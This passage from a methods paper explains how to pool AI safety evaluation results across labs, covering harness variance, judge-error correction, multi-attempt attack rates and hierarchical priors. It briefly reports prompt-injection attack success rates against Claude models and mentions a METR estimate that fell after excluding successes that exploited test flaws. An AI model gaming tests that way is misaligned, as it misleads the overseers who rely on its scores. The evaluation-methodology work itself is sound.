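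The study is an imperfect guide to differences between labs. One person designed all four interfaces and built the software mostly with Opus 4.6, one of the tested models. Excluding Opus shrinks the map-reduce effect from 7.3 to 5.6 points. Gringras also discarded 2,000 sycophancy results labeled Gemini 3 Pro because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them. A lab that doesn't check for this could report results for the wrong model.

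### When government institutes ran the same tests

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the results. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes some questions that the text doesn't answer.

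| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after joint debugging | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, yet their first results were 6.5 points apart. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found that the differences came from how the code extracted the final answer and how long an answer could be. After the fix, the standard deviation of the three log odds fell from 0.56 to 0.21, and part of what remains is sampling error.

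The SQuAD2.0 differences came instead from elicitation, so debugging would not have removed them. The US institute asked for step-by-step reasoning, gave more prescriptive instructions and spent extra time improving its prompt, while the other two used basic instructions. The standard deviation is about 0.28, but this is only a guide because the scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are not strictly proportions.

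The GSM8K result shows why an analyst should compare code before choosing a statistical method. A method that discounts disagreeing sources could only have reduced the influence of Singapore's 89.9%. Fixing the code replaced that score with a better one and removed 86% of the variance between the institutes, lowering tau from 0.56 to 0.21. By the limit given in the first section, at a violation rate of 10%, other labs' results can never add more information than about 35 target items when tau is 0.56, or about 250 when it is 0.21.

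Labs that reconcile their code and stop debugging as soon as their numbers match may leave shared errors in place, and they may never examine a result that happened to look right. It is safer for every lab to check the same number of randomly chosen transcripts, whatever its score. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members have since agreed that evaluators should use quality checks such as transcript analysis even when resources are limited.

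### The later joint exercises

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count three published joint exercises by the network. The second, published as *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), covered safety in several languages, and the third covered AI agents. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, while others contributed tasks, translations or labels. This division of work is efficient, but it provides few of the independent runs of the same test that are needed to estimate tau.

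Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report the third exercise. Half of it tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, in nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests, so the results can't show how much the institutes' harnesses differ. They do show that two language-model judges disagreed with human labels in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter than people on answers in Mandarin Chinese. Two labs using the same judge could therefore have errors in opposite directions if they tested in different languages.

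In a side experiment, South Korea varied the temperature from 0 to 1 and found no significant change in safety. This suggests that a missing temperature setting is often less serious than a missing description of the judge. The pass rates in this half of the exercise don't measure safety alone, because for some harmless but ambiguous tasks the rules counted an agent as a failure whether it did something harmful or just couldn't operate its tools.

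The other half measured hacking ability. The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia began from a common baseline and changed one setting at a time. On a set of hacking puzzles called InterCode, three versions of the agent's instructions gave success rates of 67.5%, 62.0% and 62.8% for one model and 56.5%, 55.6% and 50.8% for another. Across the three versions, the standard deviation of the log odds is about 0.13 for both models. Seah and colleagues also found that removing a single tool had no significant effect, because the agents usually worked around the loss. For example, an agent without its Python tool could still run Python from the command line.

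One of the two models performed worse at high temperatures. The other was less affected, possibly because its configuration prevented it from choosing very unlikely words. Labs that start from the same code and change little can therefore get similar results on this kind of test.

### Agent harnesses and broken scoring code

Scores can differ much more between independent agent harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* collects cases in which only the harness changed. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, an automatically improved harness raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0%. The gaps were wider on another programming test, SWE-bench Verified Mini, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved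 68% of tasks in one harness and 34% in another, and GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%.

These gaps all come from capability tests, and they are probably larger than typical because the paper uses them to argue that harnesses matter. For safety, the study of science agents described in the first section found that the attack succeeded 2% of the time against the base model and 38% of the time in the agent harness where it succeeded least often. Those two rates have a standard deviation of about 2.4 in log-odds, while the standard deviation among the agent harnesses is at most about 0.6. An analyst who pools results from a plain chat interface with agent results would therefore need a very large tau, while one who pools only agent results may not.

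Some differences between harnesses are mistakes. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 16,560 issues that developers and users had reported for 57 evaluation harnesses. Scoring errors made up 8.3% of them, or nearly 1,400. This count may miss many errors, because a scoring fault can shift a result slightly without causing a visible failure. It also doesn't measure how often published scores are wrong. Only 22.8% of the harnesses reported any uncertainty around their scores.

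Gringras describes two such faults. In one, the code looked for a single capital letter as the model's answer and sometimes found the pronoun "I" at the start of a sentence. This made two agent frameworks appear 48 points apart on a test of factual knowledge, and correcting it reduced the gap to 15 points. In the other, the code left the answer options out of a bias test, so no model chose "unknown", the answer that the test treats as unbiased, and this looked like a large increase in bias. Gringras found both faults by reading prompts and answers, after an elaborate check of alternative statistical analyses had failed to reveal the first one.

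A reasonable-looking rule for extracting answers can distort scores as much as an obvious bug. Llama 4 often mentioned several options before settling on one. When the code took the last option mentioned as the answer, Llama 4's score on one set of BBQ items rose from 76.7% to 93.0%. This is a difference of 1.4 in log odds, which is larger than the gap between Labs A and B.

Problems in the test environment can also cause failures. In the hacking tests, a keyword search found signs of problems such as missing files or failed connections in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One task told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file's real name was "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. Agents could still solve many of the affected tasks in other ways, so these percentages overstate the effect on scores.

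### A working range for tau

The table puts the main comparisons on the log-odds scale.

| What differed | Test | What it measures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four interfaces, for one model at a time | Sycophancy | Safety | 0.07 to 0.59 |
| Direct interface or map-reduce | Llama 4 on unsafe requests | Safety | 0.9 |
| Question format and scoring | TruthfulQA | Safety | 0.28 |
| Question format and scoring | Sycophancy | Safety | 0.57 |
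| Question format and scoring | BBQ | Safety | 1.4 |
| Rule for extracting answers | Llama 4 on BBQ | Safety | 1.0 |
| Three institutes' code, before and after debugging | GSM8K | Capability | 0.56, then 0.21 |
| Three institutes' prompts | SQuAD2.0 | Mostly capability | 0.28 |
| Wording of the agent's instructions | InterCode | Capability | 0.13 |
| Agent harness | SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2 | Capability | 0.27 each |
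| Agent harness | SWE-bench Verified Mini | Capability | 1.0 and 1.3 |

These values are rough because each rests on two to four results. Even the low value from GSM8K, 0.21, is statistically compatible with a tau from about 0.1 to 1.3. Most of the values also overestimate tau somewhat, because they include sampling error and researchers tend to publish striking gaps.

However, many of these comparisons change one thing at a time, while labs differ in several ways at once. If the differences are independent, their variances add. Suppose two labs' instructions contribute a standard deviation of 0.13, their scaffolds 0.35 and their question formats 0.57. The total standard deviation is √(0.13² + 0.35² + 0.57²), or 0.68.

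A weak harness or a broken tool nearly always lowers a capability score, but it can move a violation rate in either direction. For instance, an agent that can't open its email can't leak anything from it. So the safety results deserve more weight in choosing tau for a violation rate, though the capability results are useful evidence of how much engineering choices vary between teams. All of the safety rows come from a single study by one researcher, and none of the rows shows several labs independently running one safety test on one model.

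With these limits in mind, a tau of 0.2 to 0.3 seems reasonable for labs that use the same question format and judge and have compared their code. For labs that follow similar methods but haven't compared code, about 0.5 is a sensible central value, and the analysis should allow for a range of 0.2 to 1.0. Values above 1.0 mostly arise when labs use different formats, one lab has a scoring fault, or one tests a chat model and another an agent. In those cases, the analyst should try to convert or separate the results before pooling them.

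After we subtract sampling error, tau for Labs A, B and C is still about 1.0, at the top of this range. The fourth team should therefore suspect a specific cause, such as a different judge or a parsing error. Before fitting any model, it should ask each lab for a random sample of its transcripts, including answers the lab scored as safe, and rescore them by hand.

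## Converting scores to a common scale

The fourth team may find from reading transcripts that a lab correctly measured a different quantity from the one the team wants. Lab C, for example, may have tried each request three times, or used a judge that produces many false positives. The team should convert such results before pooling them, because otherwise the differences inflate tau. Some conversions need only arithmetic, others need extra data, and some are impossible.

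### Number of attempts

If an item has a chance p of producing a violation on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one violation in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 1% and K = 100, this is 63%.

Published rates are averages over items, and the formula fails for averages. Suppose half of the items have a 2% chance of a violation and the other half have none. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts produce a violation on 87% of the first half, or 43% of all items. If the item rates instead follow a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, which also has a mean of 1% but puts most items very close to zero, the overall figure is 22%. The correct method, described in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), is to apply the formula to each item and then average the results.

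For independent attempts, applying the formula to the average single-attempt rate gives the highest possible rate after K attempts. The lowest possible rate equals the single-attempt rate, and occurs when every item either always or never fails. A single-attempt rate of 1% is therefore compatible with anything from 1% to 63% after 100 attempts. The range is narrower for small K. If Lab C's 20% came from three attempts per request, its single-attempt rate is between 7.2% and 20%. At the lower end, Lab C's rate would be close to Lab B's 8%, and the standard deviation of the three labs' log odds would fall from 1.05 to 0.57.

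Results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how large the error can be in practice. The tests measured prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads during a task contains hidden malicious instructions. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close, and 99% for a hundred, which is far too high. VentureBeat described these three figures as coding results, but the coding table in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model contains different numbers:

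| Test | Thinking mode | 1 attempt | 200 attempts | Formula's prediction for 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Extended | 0.3% | 10.0% | 45% |
| Coding | Standard | 0.7% | 17.5% | 75% |
| Computer use, no added safeguards | Standard | 0.71% | 28.6% | 76% |
| Computer use, with safeguards | Standard | 0.32% | 14.3% | 47% |

Differences between scenarios could explain the gap. If a tenth of the coding scenarios had a 3% chance per attempt and the rest had none, the average would be 0.3% and 200 attempts would give 10%, as in the first row. The attacker also refined its attack over the 200 attempts, so the attempts weren't independent and the formula isn't strictly valid even for one scenario. Refinement would normally make success more likely than the formula predicts, but all four results are far below the prediction, so the scenarios probably differ a great deal. The tests also seem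 to have been small, since the 200-attempt percentages are multiples of 1/40 for coding and of 1/14 for computer use.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined this pattern in data on 159 harmful prompts. The formula described each prompt well, but for most models the average success rate approached 100% much more slowly because a few prompts had extremely low success rates. The paper recommends fitting a distribution to the single-attempt rates and calculating the K-attempt rate from it. On synthetic data, this method's estimates of how quickly success grows had about a tenth of the error of estimates extrapolated from the averages. The method also allows for items with no observed successes, whose true rates may be zero or too low to detect.

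Estimating each item separately can cause large errors here. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* gives every prompt its own beta posterior, which we can carry through any calculation. But if an item has no violations in 10 attempts, a uniform prior leads to a Beta(1, 11) posterior, which implies a 90% chance of at least one violation in 100 attempts. Fitting one distribution to all the items together avoids most of this problem.

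If the lab logged every attempt, the team can easily convert its score to a smaller number of attempts. For a single-attempt rate, the team can use the first attempt on each item. For k attempts, when an item had c violations in n logged attempts, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The team can't do this without logs, and Chouldechova and colleagues warn that problems with attack success rates are often infeasible to correct afterwards unless the lab recorded its data in great detail.

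The team should also check whether a lab counted success in any attempt or only in all of them. *Bank-World* (2026) gave agents eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. A Gemini model completed 76% of tasks at least once but none in all eight attempts, while a Claude Opus model completed 68% at least once and 24% in all eight, so which model looks better depends on the statistic. In a safety test, "safe in all eight runs" is the complement of "violated at least once", but "violated in all eight" is a different quantity. Published results for one developer's models can also use different numbers of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, a later Gray Swan test used 15 attempts, with attack success rates of 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

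### Judge errors

A judge's sensitivity is the share of true violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes. The rate it reports is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Suppose the true violation rate is 10%. A judge with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.98 will report 11.3% on average, and one with sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.90 will report 16%. The correction converts both figures to 10%.

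Raw rates are usually too high when violations are rare, because there are many more safe answers to misjudge than violations to miss. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the true violation rate at which the bias changes direction as the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates. This threshold is 29% and 25% for the two judges above, so each would tend to overstate any true rate below its threshold.

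At low rates, the corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If Lab A used a judge with sensitivity 0.95, its observed 3% becomes 2.1% when the specificity is 0.99, 1.1% when it is 0.98 and zero when it is 0.97. With the weaker judge's values, the formula gives −12%. A result that far below zero means the assumed specificity is wrong for Lab A's answers, and the team should measure the specificity again rather than round the result up to zero.

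Labs estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also labeled, so the correction adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues calculate the variance of the corrected rate θ as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁]/(Se + Sp − 1)².

Here p is the observed rate in n items, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe answers and violations that people labeled. The three terms represent uncertainty in p, Sp and Se. Suppose the weaker judge found Lab C's 40 violations in 200 items, and people labeled 100 answers of each kind. The corrected rate is 16.7% with a standard error of 6.4 points, which is as precise as a result from about 34 perfectly judged items. With the better judge, the corrected rate would be 19.4%, and the result would be as precise as one from about 143 perfectly judged items. An analyst who enters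 "40 of 200" would therefore count the weaker judge's result as almost six times as much data as it provides.

The formula can also be used to find the most efficient mix of answers for people to label. With the weaker judge and a true rate of 10%, that mix is about six safe answers for each violation. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a pilot sample of about ten of each, then using the estimated error rates to choose the mix.

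Simulation is another way to account for the uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. On 164 hand-labeled pairs, the judge had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. In each of 10,000 rounds, a program resampled the papers, drew new values for the sensitivity and specificity, and applied the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. For pooling, the team can include the same correction in its statistical model, with beta distributions for the two error rates, which also prevents negative estimates. If several labs used the same judge and the same set of labeled answers, each simulation should use the same draw of the error rates for all of them. Otherwise the model will treat a shared error as several independent errors that partly cancel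 out.

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labeled answers as on the source's answers. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a mismatch causes an error proportional to 1/J, where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 0.93 for the better judge above and 0.60 for the weaker one. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's. When Fiedler used the judge's error rates on one model's answers to correct the other model's score, a corrected comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence. In simulations with a poor judge and a large mismatch, correcting with shared error rates gave worse results than not correcting.

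The fourth team is studying one model, but the harness can cause the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that the reported rate of attack success falls as answers get longer, and suggest that the judge's error rates may change with length. If so, a lab's token limit could affect its judge's error rates as well as its model's answers. It is safest to have people label a random sample of each source's own answers. The team can then start from the rate in that sample and adjust it using the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers. In Fiedler's simulations of poor judges, a version of this method called PPI++ was more stable than the classic correction.

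Sometimes a lab gives only partial information about its judge. For its browser tests, Anthropic says that the automatic grader has near-perfect recall (sensitivity) but may produce false positives. We can't calculate the true rate from this, but it should be no higher than the reported rate, apart from sampling error.

Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge with specificity 0.98 makes independent mistakes, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 50 safe answers. The team should therefore correct for judge error on single answers before converting scores to a common number of attempts.

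No formula can convert scores from one written criterion to another. If a lab counted any engagement with a harmful request as a violation, but the target criterion requires usable help, someone has to rescore the answers. Rescoring can change results substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes that exploited flaws in the tests.

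### Reference models and harness offsets

Testers run a reference model in two harnesses to measure the difference between them. Suppose the reference model violates on 10% of items in Lab B's harness and 15% in the target harness, an increase of 0.46 in log odds. If the model of interest violates on 8% of items in Lab B's harness, adding 0.46 to its log odds gives an estimate of about 12% in the target harness.

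Measuring an offset precisely takes many items. If the reference model ran on 200 separate items in each harness, the 95% interval for the offset runs from −0.14 to 1.07, so the converted rate could be from 7% to 20%. With 2,000 items in each, the range narrows to between 10% and 14%. Using the same items in both harnesses also helps, but if the reference model never violates in either harness, its results provide almost no information about the offset.

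The fourth team can run only 40 items in its own harness, and it would learn more from testing the actual model on them than from testing a reference model. Measuring an offset makes sense mainly when the reference model is much cheaper to run, when its results already exist, or when the team will reuse the offset for several sources.

More seriously, the offset may not carry over to another model. In the Gringras study, a scaffold that splits up tasks raised Llama 4's resistance to sycophancy but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's. With Llama 4 as the reference model, we would predict a score of 77% for Opus 4.6 under that scaffold, but it actually scored 32.2%.

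Models respond differently because a harness feature only matters to a model that needs it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on long hacking tasks when the harness preserves important context as the interaction grows. A model that gives up early, or that keeps track without help, would benefit less. The playbook does not establish how harness choices affect tests of a model's propensity to misbehave, so offsets from capability tests are a poor guide to violation rates.

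Several reference models are better than one because they show how much the offset varies. If their offsets average 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the team can shift the source by 0.46 and add 0.04 (0.2 squared) to its variance. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the shift may still correct a predictable bias, but the remaining uncertainty is as large as the typical tau for labs that haven't compared code. Rerunning the model itself is the most dependable option. When METR expanded its tasks and moved to new testing software, it retested models under the new setup.

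Regression can estimate offsets from existing results when many models and harnesses overlap. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, combined four programming benchmarks with the model

log odds of success = model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty.

Few complete agents appear on more than one leaderboard, but many models and scaffolds do, and these overlaps connect the results. The approach predicted the results of new combinations better than a baseline that used only each task's average success rate. However, it assumes that each scaffold has the same effect on every model, which is false for Llama 4 and Opus 4.6. The main accuracy measure depends only on whether successes receive higher predictions than failures, so the predicted rates could all be too high. The method also can't handle a model or scaffold missing from the data, as a company's private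 product often would be.

Three labs are too few for a regression on harness settings. If the labs differ in question format, tools and token limit, many combinations of effects would fit the three results perfectly. The team should still record these settings, since they may be useful when more sources are available.

### Using individual answers

Item-level data allow a better conversion when labs have used different questions. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, separates how difficult a question is from how able the test-taker is. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, applied it to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. In their model, the probability of a safe answer has log odds

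a(θ − b),

where θ is the model's tendency to answer safely, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. Suppose a = 1 and θ = 2. On items with difficulty −1, the model violates 5% of the time, and on items with difficulty 0.6, it violates 20% of the time. Differences in items alone could therefore produce a gap nearly as large as the one between Labs A and C.

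Because θ stays on one scale when models answer different subsets of items, an analyst could estimate it from Lab A's subset and predict the violation rate on another subset. This requires item difficulties estimated from many other models. Even with 192 models, estimates of a were unstable without extra constraints. Another study, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), notes that many safety items have strong ceiling effects, meaning that nearly all models answer them safely. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped items on which every model behaved alike, since these don't help distinguish between models. An analyst has to put those items back when calculating a violation rate, or the rate will be wrong.

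The method can't convert between different kinds of safety. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance in the models' benchmark abilities, while three factors explained 77%. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusal of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89, so results from one may help predict the other. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness in refusing. The third factor, "contextual harm", came from the only two benchmarks scored by string matching, so it may partly reflect the scoring method.

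All of these answers came from one harness, with the temperature at zero and a limit of 1,024 tokens, so the study can't show whether item difficulties stay the same in another harness. One way to check is the study's person-fit statistic, which measures whether a model's pattern of answers is plausible given the item difficulties. The statistic flagged more than 90% of cases when the researchers told models to be extremely cautious on selected items only. It flagged 35% when they gave the instruction on every item, because the whole pattern mostly shifted together. A harness that produces an unusual pattern has therefore probably affected some items much more than others, and no single offset can correct for that.

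The fourth team, with a budget of 40 items, would gain little from choosing informative ones. With ten items chosen adaptively, the estimates for three benchmarks had 18–34% less error than with ten random items, but by 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The violation rate on items chosen for being informative would also not be the rate the team wants.

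A hierarchical model can include both items and harnesses:

log odds of a violation = m + dⱼ + hₛ.

Here m is the overall level, dⱼ is how strongly item j provokes violations, and hₛ is the shift from source s's harness. The shifts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation tau. HiBayES, the UK institute's software, fits models of this general kind to individual scores, and Luettgau and colleagues list testing conditions and agent scaffolds among the effects it can estimate. In one of their examples, agents solved many tasks either always or never. A model that let success rates vary beyond ordinary sampling error fitted these results better than one that didn't.

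To get a violation rate from such a model, the analyst has to average over the items. If the items' log odds of a violation have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 2, a typical item has a violation rate of 5%, but the average over all items is about 13%. A few very provocative items account for much of the difference.

If every lab shares its item-level data, the team can fit this model to all the answers, including its own 40, and doesn't need a separate prior built from summaries. The model can account for shared items and, if it has labeled answers, for judge errors. The team still needs a prior from summaries when some labs publish only totals. If it wants to fix the prior before testing, it can fit the model to the other labs' answers alone and record the prediction for a new harness. Three labs provide only three values of hₛ, however detailed their data are, so tau remains very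 uncertain.

Even complete logs don't make all scores comparable. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that inferring how an agent will act from a model's answers to questions relies on a strong and unsubstantiated assumption, partly because agents receive longer and more complex inputs. An offset can't correct for this unless the same model has run in both settings, in which case the team already has the agent result it wanted.

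| Difference between source and target | Can the team convert it? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One reports safe answers, the other violations | Yes | Subtract from 100%, if every answer counts as one or the other |
| Judge with known error rates | Yes | The correction formula, with its added uncertainty |
| Judge with unknown error rates | With extra data | Human labels for a sample of that source's answers |
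| Different written criterion | With extra data | Stored answers to rescore |
| Several attempts, but the target is one | With extra data | The first attempt on each item; the average alone gives only a range |
| One attempt, but the target is many | With extra data | Repeated independent attempts on each item |
| Different items from a common pool | With extra data | Item difficulties from many models |
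| Different harness, similar task | Partly, with extra data | Several reference models run in both harnesses |
| Attacker who adapts between attempts, with a different attempt limit | No, unless logs cover the target's limit | A new test with the target's limit |
| Different behavior, such as truthfulness instead of refusal | No | A new test |
| Questionnaire instead of an agent | No | A new test |

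## Building the prior from other labs' results

After selection and conversion, each remaining source is summarized by its numbers of violations and test items. The MAP model predicts the target's violation rate from these counts by treating the target as one more source whose results are not yet known.

### The hierarchical model

Suppose source i found yᵢ violations in nᵢ items, and its true violation rate is pᵢ. The model has two levels:

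yᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ), where pᵢ has log odds θᵢ

θ₁, …, θₖ and θ* ~ Normal(mu, tau²)

The first level describes sampling error. A lab with a true rate of 10% that tests 200 items will usually find between 12 and 28 violations. The second level describes differences between harnesses, where mu is the average log odds and tau is the standard deviation around it. The target's log odds, θ*, come from the same distribution as the sources', which is the exchangeability assumption.

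The analyst knows neither mu nor tau, so both need priors. The prior for mu is usually vague. Weber and colleagues use a normal distribution on the log-odds scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, which covers rates from 2% to 98%. This is wide enough for placebo responses, but a violation rate of 0.2% would be more than three standard deviations from the mean, so an analyst who expects rare violations should use a wider prior.

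The usual prior for tau is a half-normal distribution, the right half of a bell curve centered on zero, so larger values are less plausible. With scale s, half of the probability lies below 0.67s and 95% below 1.96s.

No simple formula gives the prediction, so software simulates it. The program draws a mu and a tau that are plausible given the sources' counts, draws θ* from Normal(mu, tau²), and converts θ* to a rate. After many thousands of repetitions, the simulated rates form the MAP prior. They reflect uncertainty about the average and about tau, as well as the target's own departure from the average. Many meta-analyses report only an interval for the average, which is too narrow for predicting the rate on a new harness.

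### From simulated rates to beta distributions

The team needs to write down its prior before testing, and thousands of simulated rates are awkward to publish, so the software approximates them with a weighted mixture of beta distributions, usually two or three. When new data arrive, the software updates each beta distribution as before and multiplies its weight by the probability of the new data under that distribution before the update. It then rescales the weights to sum to one.

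Weber and colleagues demonstrate this by refitting the eight earlier placebo groups that the spondylitis trial's statisticians had summarized as Beta(11, 32). With a half-normal prior of scale 1, the estimate of tau was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.86. The predicted placebo response rate was 26%, with an interval from 12% to 47%. Their free software, RBesT, tried mixtures of up to four beta distributions and chose this one:

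0.64 × Beta(17.5, 52.8) + 0.36 × Beta(3.5, 8.7)

The two components have similar means, 25% and 29%, but the first carries as much information as 70 patients and the second only as much as 12. Roughly speaking, the first represents the possibility that trials differ little, and the second the possibility that they differ a lot. One of the trial's six new placebo patients responded, which would raise the first component's weight from 64% to 68%. If five of the six had responded, its weight would have fallen to 32%, and the earlier trials would have had much less influence. A single beta distribution can't adjust in this way. (The vague component, which the next section covers, strengthens the effect.)

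### How much a mixture is worth

The effective sample size of a single Beta(a, b) is a + b, but statisticians have proposed several definitions for mixtures, and these give different values. Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019) compared them on the same eight placebo groups in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*. A single beta distribution fitted to the MAP prior had an effective sample size of 26 patients. The method the paper recommends gave 36 for a two-part mixture and 38 for a three-part mixture. An older method gave 57 and 91 for the same two mixtures, although their curves were nearly identical.

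The recommended method averages the ratio of the prior's information to the information in one observation. Neuenschwander and colleagues prefer it because it is consistent with prediction. If the prior is worth 36 patients and the trial adds 10, the posterior should be worth 46 on average. The older methods fail this test. Averaging the sizes of the prior's components also doesn't work, since the weighted average of 70 and 12 is 49 rather than 36. A report that says a prior is "worth 50 items" should therefore name the method used to calculate that number.

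When violations are rare, the recommended method can be undefined. This happens for a beta distribution whose first parameter is below 1, meaning that the prior contains less than one violation's worth of information. Publishing the prior's 95% interval is clearer in that case.

### Why two steps match one joint analysis

As the first section noted, fitting one model to all the data after the target test gives the same answer. The reason is that the joint posterior factors as

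p(θ* | y*, y₁, …, yₖ) ∝ p(y* | θ*) × p(θ* | y₁, …, yₖ).

Here y* is the number of violations in the target test. The last term is the MAP prior, and the term before it is the usual update with new data. The factoring works because, once we know the target's true rate, the other labs' counts provide no further information about y*.

In the joint analysis, the target data also change the estimate of tau. In the two-step analysis, they have the same effect through the mixture weights. A surprising target result moves weight to the wide component, just as it would raise tau in the joint analysis. The two answers differ only by simulation error and the small error in the beta approximation.

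The argument fails if the target test reuses a source's items. If the shared requests happen to be unusually provocative, the errors in both tests go in the same direction, so the other lab's count helps predict the target's count even when θ* is known. The team should then use fresh items or fit a joint model that includes the items.

### Four labs that roughly agree

The three labs used so far disagree too much for their results to be worth many target items. Suppose instead that four labs, A to D, each test 200 items and find 30, 36, 40 and 34 violations, which is 140 in 800, or 17.5%. Averaging the log odds, with more weight for the more precise results, gives 17.6%.

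A normal approximation lets us see what the model does with these counts. At this rate, each lab's log odds have a sampling variance of 1/(200 × 0.176 × 0.824), or about 0.035. If we knew tau, the prediction for the target would have variance

V = tau² + (tau² + 0.035)/4.

The first term is the target's departure from the average, and the second is the uncertainty in an average of four labs. To express V as a number of items, we can use the fact that a beta distribution worth N items has variance p(1 − p)/(N + 1). Converting this to log odds gives

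N ≈ 1/(p(1 − p)V) − 1.

| Tau | Predicted 95% range for the target | Target items the prior is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11% to 28% | 78 |
| 0.5 | 7% to 39% | 20 |
| 1 | 2% to 66% | 4 |

If tau were zero, the formula would return nearly the full 800 items. With a tau of 0.5, which the evidence on harness effects suggests for labs that haven't compared code, the prior is worth only about 20 items and is close to Beta(3.6, 16.9). A team that can run 40 items of its own would still gain from it, since its estimate would rest on the equivalent of about 60.

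### The ceiling

More data from other labs can't solve this problem, because of the limit mentioned in the first section. To derive it, suppose infinitely many labs each tested infinitely many items. We would then know mu and tau exactly, but the target's log odds would still vary around mu with variance tau². One target item provides information equivalent to a variance of 1/(p(1 − p)), and N items reduce this to 1/(N p(1 − p)). Setting that equal to tau² gives the ceiling:

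N ≈ 1/(tau² × p(1 − p)).

With a tau of 0.5 and a rate of 17.6%, the ceiling is about 27 items after subtracting 1 as before. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, call this ceiling the prior maximum sample size and express it in terms of the ratio of tau to the standard deviation of a single observation. The ceiling is 16 observations if that ratio is a quarter and 4 if it is a half.

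The four labs already provide 20 of the possible 27. If each of them tested unlimited items instead of 200, the prior would be worth only 21. Four more labs with 200 items each would raise it to 23 and also help estimate tau. For this purpose, funding tests at new labs is usually better than funding larger tests at the same labs.

The ceiling in items rises as violations become rarer. With a tau of 0.5, it is about 400 items at a violation rate of 1%, compared with 27 at 17.6%. Those items contain about four and five violations respectively. At low rates, the ceiling is close to 1/tau² violations, so unlimited data from other labs are worth about 16 observed violations if tau is 0.25, four if it is 0.5 and one if it is 1. Four violations' worth of evidence is valuable to a team that can run only 40 items and expects a rate near 1%, because its own test will probably find no violations.

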